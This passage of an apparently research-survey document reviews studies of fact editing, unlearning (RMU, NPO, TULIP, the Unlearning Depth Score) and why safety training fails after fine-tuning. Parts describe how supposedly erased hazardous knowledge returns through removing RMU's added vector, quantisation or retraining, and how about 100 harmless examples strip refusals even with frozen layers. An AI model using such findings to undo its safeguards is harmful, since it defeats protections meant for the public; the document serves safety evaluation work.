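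When a model answers a two-step question, editing a later layer improves accuracy if the edited fact is the second step but reduces it if the fact is the first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ROME edits at several depths in GPT-J. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy was 28 per cent for an edit at layer 5 and 3 per cent for one at layer 20. When it was the second step, accuracy rose from 4 per cent at layer 5 to 10 per cent at layer 20, even though the later edit was much less reliable under rewording.

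They then put copies of the edit in six layers, which raised average accuracy from 16 to 32 per cent. All of the gain came from second-step edits, where the correct answer is the new answer. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 76 to 17 per cent, so some of the gain may come from the model giving the new answer to almost any prompt. Zhang and colleagues also edit both shallow and deep layers, but they use two-step prompts to calculate the deeper edits.

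Edits to the first step of a reasoning chain can fail even when the model states the new fact perfectly. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 213 questions where the new answer is only an intermediate step, such as naming the head of state of a person's new country. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the models answered 30 per cent correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the same chains with their original facts. Training on CaKE's specially written reasoning examples made little difference.

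Shi traced the failure to the phrase that stands for the intermediate answer, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's vector for this phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 per cent of cases after fine-tuning, up from 23 per cent before. Replacing it with the model's own vector for the new country raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. The second step therefore still worked but received the wrong input.

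LEGIBLE, a method that adds this vector as a training target, raised accuracy on the full test to between 62 and 71 per cent. AlphaEdit, which has no such target, reached 46 to 53 per cent but disturbed neighbouring facts much less. AlphaEdit also moved the phrase's vector closer to the new country than to the old one in 68 per cent of the relevant layers, so its edits changed more than the final answer, at least when the prompt named the edited subject. When the edited fact was the second step, AlphaEdit's accuracy was only 6 to 12 per cent.

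A model can get a two-step question wrong without relying on the old fact. In 25 to 56 per cent of errors after fine-tuning or CaKE, the model gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, for example naming "England" as a head of state. An answer that follows from the old fact is better evidence that the fact remains. After an edit that changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, the fine-tuned model still gave "Rome" as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

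### What to report

A tester should give the following results for the same set of edits:

- The probabilities and ranks of the old and new answers on the edited prompt and its paraphrases. He and colleagues found the old answer among GPT-J's ten most likely tokens after 46 per cent of edits, but a plausible city may rank highly anyway, so the ranks of comparable wrong answers are needed too.
- The rate at which prefixes bring back the old answer, with a third answer as a control and a sample of edits that nobody selected for failure.
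- Accuracy on the subject's other properties, including prompts that mention the edited fact.
- Two-step accuracy separately for first-step and second-step edits, beside the unedited model's accuracy on the original chains, with a count of the wrong answers that follow from the old fact.
- The share of edits that pruning reverses on held-out facts, the share of weights it removes, its effect on unrelated text, and the result for random masks of the same size.

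If the old answer returns under a well-controlled test, the edit overrode the old fact. If it doesn't, a different prompt or mask might still recover it, so the report should state which tests the edit passed and how hard the tester tried.

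## Testing whether unlearning removed knowledge or only blocked it

Unlearning should leave a model as if it had never seen certain training data, rather than give it a new answer as an edit does. Developers use it to try to remove private records, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. They divide the data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. That retain-only model is the usual reference for judging unlearning. But a model that matches its answers may still contain the old knowledge, with something overriding it, as with edited facts.

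Much of the research uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000, then make it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them, called the forget set. No pretraining text mentions these authors, so a second copy fine-tuned without the forget set serves as a reference model that never learned that material. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, has no such reference model because that knowledge is scattered across the pretraining text.

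### What the upper layers receive

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the forget-set answers become less probable. Used alone it tends to wreck the model, so a version called gradient difference also trains on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead weakens the push as an answer becomes less probable. Its loss for one answer is

-(2/β) log σ(-β log(p/p0))

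where p is the answer's current probability, p0 is its probability in the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating this gives 2σ(β log(p/p0)) times the push of gradient ascent. The factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it is 0.40 once the answer is a millionth as probable as it was.

Both losses depend only on the output, so training can satisfy them without changing the layers that recall the fact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the residual stream before and after unlearning, on the same inputs in five languages. The cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, dropping slightly more for Chinese, and then fell sharply. The paper concludes that the lower layers still encode the knowledge. This is plausible, but a single fact may take up so little of the residual stream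 that removing it would also leave the cosine similarity near 1.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the stream directly. It takes a random direction u and trains three neighbouring layers to minimise

||h(forget) - c u||² + α ||h(retain) - h_original(retain)||²

where h is the stream leaving the highest of the three, c sets the length of the target vector and α sets how strongly the method protects retain-set text. On forget-set text, the layers above then receive almost the same vector whatever the tokens are. Those layers keep their original weights, but their input no longer carries the information they need.

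Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that RMU lowered the highest logit at each generated token, so the model became less confident and gave wrong or nonsensical answers. They also explain why automated searches for jailbreak strings fail against RMU. Such a search follows the gradient of the output with respect to the prompt's tokens, and that gradient is close to zero if every token leads to the same vector. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

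With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked in Zephyr-7B when applied at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31, where the residual stream was already longer than the target. To match a shorter target, the three layers that RMU trains would have to cancel most of what the layers below them have written, which they probably can't do. Adaptive RMU avoids this problem by making the target five times as long as the stream. At layer 7, ordinary RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 28.8 per cent, and adaptive RMU cut it to 23.7 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1 per cent to 56.8 with ordinary RMU and 55.0 with adaptive RMU.

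*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the vector that RMU adds as "junk" that floods the residual stream. Removing the vector mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge. RMU therefore blocked at least some of the knowledge. The rest may have been erased, or blocked in a way that this intervention doesn't undo.

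### Which parts of the model change

An MLP's output is a sum of stored value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Unlearning could change the stored vectors, the coefficients, or the information that attention delivers. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested each possibility by putting the original model's version back into an unlearned Llama 2 7B or OLMo 7B, five neighbouring layers at a time. The models had unlearned ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter, through gradient difference or DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The recovery score was

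1 - (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits.

Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together scored over 0.9. The near-zero score alone doesn't prove that the value vectors survived unlearning, because restored vectors have little effect while their coefficients are wrong. The stronger evidence is that the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original logits once the coefficients were restored. However, those coefficients came from the original model, which could still produce the answer, and in layers so close to the output they may already have encoded that answer.

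Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for neurons that suppress the answer a model was trained to forget. They scored each neuron's influence as its activation multiplied by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, so erasure should reduce the positive scores. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, most of the methods tested strengthened negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" because they hide knowledge that other neurons still support. Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes changes in negative influence, so that training has to reduce positive influence instead.

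These scores estimate the effect of a very small change in each activation. Ablating the suppressing neurons would be a stronger test, since the answer should return if they block it. This kind of block resembles copy suppression, except that unlearning created it. Later training that disturbs the suppressing neurons could restore the old answer.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure how much of the knowledge remains at each layer. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) uses three models: a full model trained on all the data, a retain-only model, and the unlearned model. They give the full model a forget-set question and its correct answer. At one layer, they replace the full model's residual stream with another model's, only at the positions that predict the key words of the answer, and measure how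 far the log-probability of those words falls.

In stage 1, the replacement comes from the retain-only model. The drop at layer l, averaged over the tokens of the key words, is

D1_l = average of (log p_full - log p_patched)

A large D1 means that the full model's stream carries knowledge there that the retain-only model lacks. The score leaves out layers where D1 is 0.05 or less. Stage 2 repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's stream to get D2_l. The layer erasure ratio is

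LER_l = D2_l / D1_l, limited to between 0 and 1

The score for one question weights each layer by the knowledge found there in stage 1:

UDS = sum of (D1_l × LER_l) / sum of D1_l

The model's score is the average over all questions, with 0 for intact knowledge and 1 for erasure to the level of the retain-only model. An invented three-layer example shows the calculation:

| Layer | D1 | D2 | LER | D1 × LER |
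|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 (limited from 1.2) | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.0 | | | 2.1 |

The score is 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70, but the full model can still recover most of the knowledge from layer 1. The top layer counts most because D1 is largest there, as in Lee and colleagues' example question. If unlearning had changed nothing below layer 3, the score would still have been 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.50. An intermediate score can therefore come from partial erasure throughout the model or from a complete block near the output, so the ratio at each layer is worth reporting too.

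Lee and colleagues validated UDS on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. To test what they call faithfulness, they compared 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. In a random pair with one model from each group, the model trained without the forget set had the higher score 97.1 per cent of the time. The best cut-off between the groups was 0.77. The score also rose roughly in proportion to the share of the forget set left out of training, from 0.15 for a tenth to 0.50 for half and 1 for all of it.

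The robustness test used 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. UDS had the highest combined score of the 20 measures compared, at 0.932. This combines 0.968 for staying stable when the weights are rounded to 4 bits and 0.900 for behaving as it does in a retain-only model when both models are trained on the forget set for one epoch. A model can start giving the forgotten answers again while its UDS hardly changes, so a stable score doesn't justify skipping repeat tests after rounding and retraining, although Lee and colleagues suggest it could. They report that one epoch of retraining can quickly bring answers back by changing how the model produces output.

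### Deep and shallow unlearning

One case study compares UDS with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest. The model had been trained to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer "historical fiction". The logit lens showed the answer as completely erased at the layers shown between 7 and 13, and gave an overall erasure score of 0.80. UDS was only 0.21, because the full model's upper layers could still recover the answer from the same vectors. Unlearning had apparently changed how the stream encoded the answer without removing it.

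In a second case study, a model trained directly to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" had an average UDS of 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, book titles and other facts. Lee and colleagues think that "I don't know" partially negates "yes" but has no connection with a person's name. However, the 0.62 average comes from just 21 questions, and a retain-only model can often guess "yes". That would make D1 small and the ratios noisy, and noisy ratios limited to between 0 and 1 tend to average somewhere in the middle.

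The next table gives the UDS of one model per method. Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings for good results on forgetting, privacy and general ability, without using UDS.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match its own earlier predictions with the forgotten token's logit lowered | 0.87 |
| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Lower the answer's probability, adjusted for its length | 0.74 |
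| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" | 0.69 |
| RMU | Move the stream towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | Lower the answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | Lower the answer's probability while training on the retain set | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.25 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the 0.77 cut-off, and UNDIAL did badly on tests that try to detect from a model's outputs whether it had trained on the data. The ranking also depends on the settings. A learning rate 2.5 times as high raised NPO's score by 0.20, bringing it almost level with AltPO's.

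RMU's score may overstate how much knowledge it removed. Inserting RMU's junk vector into the full model should make the answer's probability collapse whether or not the knowledge is still present, and UDS would count that collapse as erasure. The Alignment Forum result suggests that clearing the junk would bring some of this knowledge back.

The most serious limit is the need for a retain-only model. Stage 2 can run without one, and the average D2 ranked the 150 models almost exactly as UDS did (a rank correlation of 0.994). But without stage 1, no value means "erased", so a developer can tell which of two methods erased knowledge more deeply but not whether either erased it deeply enough. This problem applies to hazardous knowledge from pretraining, where it matters most whether the knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues also tested only TOFU and short factual answers. Capping the ratio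 at 1 hides damage beyond the retain-only level, so the model's general ability needs a separate check.

### Can the unlearned model use what remains?

UDS feeds the unlearned model's residual stream into the full model's upper layers, which were trained on the forgotten facts. If the unlearned model can't recover those facts from the same vectors with its own upper layers, it may no longer have the knowledge in any useful sense.

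An experiment by Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, answers part of this objection. They ran a retain-only Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and replaced its residual stream at the last token with the full model's. On its own, the retain-only model predicted 61 per cent of the answer tokens, since many are obvious from the preceding words. With the replacement, it predicted all of them. The replacement already worked at an intermediate layer, at a depth that varied widely between tokens. This is more informative than success near the output, where a patch nearly always works. Upper layers that were never trained on a fact can evidently turn a vector that encodes it into words.

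But this vector came from a model that had not undergone unlearning, and nobody had trained the upper layers to suppress it. The unlearned model's upper layers may have been trained to do this. A direct test is to feed the original model's residual stream into those layers. If the answer appears, those layers can still decode it and the block is in the lower layers. If it doesn't, the upper layers are probably part of the block, although combining two different models could also cause the failure.

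Recovering accuracy by restoring a model's original features does not prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put selected features of an original image classifier back into unlearned versions, amplifying the difference between the original and unlearned features tenfold. This restored accuracy on the forgotten class for most unlearning methods, but it also raised accuracy from 0 to over 95 per cent in a model retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without that class. The researchers attribute this to features learned in pretraining, but such a strong intervention may itself have supplied the information about the class.

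The objection is strongest for a hosted model whose users can only send prompts. If no prompt brings the knowledge out, it matters little to them that another network could read it. But someone with the weights can train the upper layers to read it again, so the developer of an open-weight model should treat readable knowledge as a risk.

### Choosing where to unlearn

Kim and colleagues argue that no single layer is right for unlearning every forget-set answer, because the answers form at different depths. Their method, TULIP, uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the answer remains the top prediction through the final layer. It then trains the residual stream at that layer to be perpendicular to the answer's row of the output matrix. This loss can change only the layers up to that layer, and a second loss preserves the residual stream on the retain set.

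The TOFU evaluation measured forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the data to be retained. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between them. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5 per cent of the data, TULIP averaged 0.89, the next best method 0.54 and RMU 0.14. TULIP chooses a layer for each input, and it worked less well when its loss was applied at any one fixed layer or a few layers above or below the chosen one. In a single run, choosing the layer for each input also raised RMU's p-value from 0.09 to 0.39.

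The advantage is less clear for hazardous knowledge. TULIP cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 37.0 per cent and left MMLU at 52.8, both better than the 45.2 and 51.2 that Kim and colleagues obtained with RMU. But Huu-Tien and colleagues reached 28.8 and 56.8 with RMU at layer 7 of the same model, so a well-tuned fixed layer did better than TULIP, at least on biology. TULIP also trains against the logit lens, which can miss recoverable knowledge, as the "historical fiction" example showed. A high UDS would therefore be better evidence for TULIP than a logit-lens result.

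Fang and colleagues instead use causal tracing to choose layers, looking for the MLPs that contribute most to recall. Even layers with high tracing scores differed in how well they worked, so they avoid both ends of the high-scoring range. This fits the earlier finding that tracing gives little information about where to edit a fact.

### Does the forgetting last?

Unlearning often moves each weight only slightly, and quantisation can undo such a move. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning has moved from 0.52 to 0.54 rounds to 0.5, just as the original did. In the test comparing the unlearned model with a retain-only one, rounding TULIP's weights to 8 bits left the p-value at 0.92, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.30. The drop is a warning sign, though 0.30 is still well above the usual 0.05 threshold for distinguishing the two models. RMU's p-value rose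 from 0.14 to 0.50 after rounding to 8 bits, which shows that the p-value is an erratic measure of forgetting.

Retraining is a harsher test. Yang and colleagues made two 3-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities, then retrained them on 10 or 30 per cent of the forget set, or on 1,000 unrelated examples from Alpaca. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy, in per cent, on forgotten questions that weren't in the retraining data. Accuracy was 0 before retraining.

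| Method | Llama 3.2: 10% | 30% | Alpaca | Qwen2.5: 10% | 30% | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 73 | 17 | 53 | 67 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 48 | 55 | 33 | 28 | 43 | 23 |
| DPO | 32 | 47 | 15 | 48 | 59 | 36 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 48 | 18 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 14 | 42 | 47 | 24 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 29 | 13 |

The training procedure uses 33 per cent as the score for random guessing. A score of 0 before retraining is therefore suspicious, because a model that had only lost the facts would sometimes guess right. The lower scores after retraining don't establish that the model recovered the facts, because a model that merely stopped avoiding the right answers would score about a third. Scores of 50 per cent and above are much stronger evidence. Where a retain-only model exists, it should go through the same retraining as a control, and only the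 unlearned model's gain beyond the control's counts as recovery.

It takes less work to look for signs of recoverable knowledge than to attack the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) take a model's activations for a question and subtract its activations for the same question with the names removed. The differences tend to point in the same direction for a concept the model knows and scatter for an invented one. This method distinguished Harry Potter from the invented authors in the TOFU dataset in all ten models tested.

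After unlearning, activation geometry correlated moderately with how much knowledge attacks recovered, but the direction depended on the attack. Greater scatter went with less recovery from examples placed in the prompt (a correlation of -0.51), while a related measure of spread went with more recovery from adding a steering vector (+0.48). No measure reliably predicted whether an attacker could detect the training data. The strongest correlations, around -0.85 to -0.89, came from late layers, but they were based on just 11 and 15 models and found by searching every layer. Gradient ascent left the geometry of Llama 3 8B almost unchanged even though the model had stopped reproducing the answers, while RMU changed it more. Yet gradient ascent was the only method that consistently reduced the steering attack to near chance. Activation geometry may help decide which models to examine first, but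 it can't yet replace the attacks.

### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | What it needs | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model still give the answer? | Rewordings, other languages and multiple-choice questions, scored against guessing | The unlearned model | Refusals and nonsense can hide knowledge |
| Do its lower layers still encode the answer? | UDS, with the ratio for each layer | The full and retain-only models | Junk in the stream can pass for erasure |
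| Can its own upper layers still read it? | Running them on the original model's stream | The original model | The mixture of two models may fail for other reasons |
| What blocks the answer? | Restoring coefficients, or ablating suppressing neurons | The original model, for restoring | Restored activations may carry the answer with them |
| Will the forgetting last? | Quantisation, and retraining on unrelated text or part of the forget set | A retain-only model under the same treatment | New learning can look like recovery |

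A developer without a retain-only model can still run most of these tests and use stage 2 of UDS to compare unlearning methods. If training on a few hundred unrelated examples raises accuracy on the unlearned material well above guessing, the developer can still conclude that the knowledge was in the weights.

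## Judging whether safety training will survive further fine-tuning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, but most safety training leaves the knowledge in and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. If customers then fine-tune the model on medical notes, legal questions or code, it may answer requests that it used to refuse. This can happen even when the new data contains nothing harmful, unlike the data that causes emergent misalignment. Whether refusal survives depends on what safety training changed and on how the other layers respond when later training disturbs those changes.

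### Toxic neurons that stayed in place

In an early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. They first found MLP neurons whose value vectors promote insults and swear words, then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors, had hardly changed (all cosine similarities with the original weights were above 0.99).

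The toxic neurons wrote less because the residual stream no longer triggered them as strongly. Small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the stream away from the triggering directions. Most of the neurons behind this offset were inactive on the test prompts, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero, so each still adds a little to the stream. Because thousands of them contributed, the stream could move without any single weight changing much. DPO had bypassed the toxic computation without removing it, so when the researchers made seven toxic neurons easier to trigger, toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

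Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect on toxicity passes through the toxic neurons. In four models without DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24 per cent of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B, and only about 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons wrote less in the toxic direction and the rest wrote more, so the net effect is a small difference between two large sums. Setting all the neurons that wrote less to their post-DPO activations reproduced about 85 per cent of the drop in Llama and more than the whole drop in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral. The excess is unsurprising, because the test leaves out the neurons that wrote more. The test can't show which weights started the change,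 since a neuron's activation depends on its input as well as its own weights.

### A change that only some inputs trigger

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked at the weight changes themselves. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with safe and unsafe instructions, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. If W is an MLP's first matrix before safety training, the matrix afterwards is W + ΔW. A simplified ΔW with a single direction on each side shows what they found:

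ΔW a = (v · a) u

Here a is the input, v is the input direction the change responds to, and u is the direction of the vector it adds to the output. If v · a is 0.9 for an unsafe request and 0.02 for a safe one, the change adds a large vector for the unsafe request and almost nothing for the safe one. In the experiments, u lay mostly in directions that W itself could not produce. This would also be true of many random directions, because W has more outputs than inputs, but the tendency was stronger than after ordinary instruction training. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers.

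Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them. Further fine-tuning could cause the same problem. If it shifts the residual stream so that v · a falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the safety weights remain in place but add very little to the stream. Jain and colleagues concentrated on the last two layers because the clusters were clearest there, so their results don't rule out important changes in earlier layers.

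### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

More recent work separates recognising harm from refusing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can tell harmful from harmless requests using a base model's activations, and that safety training doesn't consistently make the classifiers more accurate. MLPs produce the refusal, mostly at the start of the answer, so a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply.

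Refusal also comes partly from pretraining. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with no safety training refused between 15 and 48 per cent of harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found a circuit containing under 1 per cent of the parameters. This circuit refused every harmful test request when run alone, and disabling it in the full model left almost no refusals.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base models to refuse by imitation, by imitation with written reasoning, and by preference training. In Llama 3.1 8B, attacks from one benchmark succeeded 34 per cent of the time after imitation, 7 per cent after imitation with reasoning and 1 per cent after preference training, compared with 66 per cent for the base model. The direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless prompts also differed between the three trained models,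 and the reasoning model's direction was furthest from the other two. A low attack success rate before further fine-tuning can therefore come from different internal changes, which may not be equally durable.

### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether safety training survives further fine-tuning. They gave some copies of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned every copy on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows attack success, the percentage of harmful requests for which another language model judged the answer unsafe.

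| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
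| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

A perfect safety score before fine-tuning did not predict a good one afterwards. The Llama copy trained on 256 extra safety examples started at a perfect 0 per cent, but ended up worse than the copy without extra examples in all four fine-tuning runs. A version of Llama safety-trained with DPO also went from 0 to 67 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 examples. LoRA did much less damage than full fine-tuning at 100 examples, but its advantage shrank as the data grew.

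Some earlier studies attributed the loss of safety to a few unusual fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the least conflict, using two ways of measuring it. For the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples, attack success was 54 per cent with one measure and 62 per cent with the other, compared with 83 per cent for a random selection. For the copy trained on 10,000, one of the two selections led to higher attack success than random selection did. Choosing data carefully can reduce the damage but doesn't prevent it.

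Guo and colleagues contrast this collapse with milder losses of general ability. The contrast is clear in Qwen, where the MMLU score of the 256-example copy fell only from 74.0 to 70.9 per cent. In Llama it fell from 66.5 to 52.5 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent, so Llama lost about a third of its score above chance. Safety was more fragile than knowledge in Llama too, but the fine-tuning had damaged the model quite broadly.

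### What Fisher sharpness measures

To find where refusal is fragile, Guo and colleagues calculated how sensitive it is to small changes in each weight matrix. For each harmful prompt, take the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average over prompts of

g gᵀ

Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the sharpness. It belongs to the direction in which a small move has the greatest effect, and a move of length ε in that direction raises the loss by about

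½ λ ε²

If λ becomes 11.2 times as large, the same move does 11.2 times as much harm, and a move 30 per cent as long does as much harm as the original move did before λ rose.

Extra safety training lowered the sharpness of refusal by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a model trained on science questions, the last layer's sharpness rose by a factor of only 1.2. The researchers conclude that safety training leaves refusal dependent on a narrow route through the late MLPs, which later fine-tuning easily disrupts.

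The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness may be a result of lost refusal, not its cause. Sharpness is measured here with gradients on a fixed refusal text. These gradients are close to zero when the model gives that text a probability near 1, and they grow once the model stops refusing. Sharpness would therefore fall after successful safety training and rise after any loss of refusal. The model was also unusually flat by this measure just before the collapse, which should have made it robust. The pattern across layers is better evidence, because weaker refusal alone would tend to raise sharpness in the middle layers too.

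### The layerwise refusal margin

The output-routing account makes a claim about activations as well: the refusal signal should survive fine-tuning but lose to a stronger one. Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer's residual stream at the position that predicts the first word of the answer, and calculated

margin = highest refusal logit - highest compliance logit

where each logit comes from a fixed list of tokens that typically begin a refusal or a compliant answer. In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal logit overtook the compliance logit in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher. This looks like override. A check on harmless prompts would make it more convincing, because tokens that begin refusals may gain some probability on any request.

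### Where the patching effect first rises

Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying at later layers restored more of the difference in margin between the two models, reaching 96.9 per cent at the last layer. They take this as evidence that the last layer causes the failure, but a patch at the last layer restores nearly all of the difference whichever layer the damage began in. The result mainly shows that fine-tuning's changes to the final normalisation and the output matrix account for little of the difference.

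The depth at which the effect first rises is more informative. If copying in the original stream at layer 15 restores refusal, the fine-tuned layers above 15 can still turn that stream into a refusal, and the damage that matters is below. If copying it in has no effect until layer 30, the layers in between may be damaged. However, Guo and colleagues patched only one token position. The layers above the patch still attend to the other positions, which came from the damaged model, and could overwrite the patch with information from them. The late rise could therefore come from patching only one position, as well as from damage in the late layers.

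Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, avoided this problem by patching every position in both the prompt and the answer as the model generated it. They tested six safety-trained models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, after LoRA training on harmful examples. Patching low layers restored almost no refusals, but over a few layers higher up, refusals jumped back to near their original rate. The jump came about halfway up in four of the models, two-thirds of the way up in another and four-fifths in the last. Patching in activations from a harmless prompt restored almost nothing, so the recovery depended on what the stream contained.

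These models had apparently lost their refusals well below the last layer. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues used harmless data and changed all the weights. Repeating the patch at every position on their models would show whether harmless fine-tuning does its damage in later layers.

### Why protecting the right layers may not help

One possible defence, given this jump, is to freeze every layer up to that depth during fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues tried this, and with enough harmful data the models still lost nearly all their refusals. Patching showed that the damage had moved, since it now restored refusal only above the frozen layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the jump moved from the middle of the network to near the top. Training only a few of the lowest layers also removed most refusals in all six models. Every layer above kept its original weights,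 so those layers must have passed the change on or amplified it.

Freezing did help when the training data contained only a little harmful material, as can happen by accident. A second defence, which removes the largest components of the weight update after training, worked well in one training set-up but less well when the researchers changed ordinary settings. As with edited facts, finding where a model computes something doesn't show that changes elsewhere will leave that computation intact.

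Lee, Lee and colleagues also tested whether the damaged models could still distinguish harmful prompts. They trained a classifier on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged version. A random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one between 75 and 99.5 per cent of the time. But this is weak evidence that safety training survived, because newly trained classifiers did almost as well on base models without safety training (91 to 94 per cent) as on their safety-trained versions (95 to 98 per cent).

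The classifier's original cut-off worked much less well, sorting at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. This happened because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction. A later layer that triggers refusal only when its input exceeds a fixed level could fail in the same way, even if its weights didn't change.

### Restoring the refusal direction

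If fine-tuning mostly weakens or overrides refusal, restoring it should take little training. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0 per cent in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut attack success without any training, from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one Llama copy and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another.

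Guo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representation of harm survived the fine-tuning. That is plausible, but a refusal is the natural way to continue any answer after an apology, and ten examples might teach a model to refuse too much. They report no test of whether the repaired models refused harmless requests. General abilities mostly held up after recovery, although one Llama copy lost more than 10 percentage points on yes-or-no reading questions.

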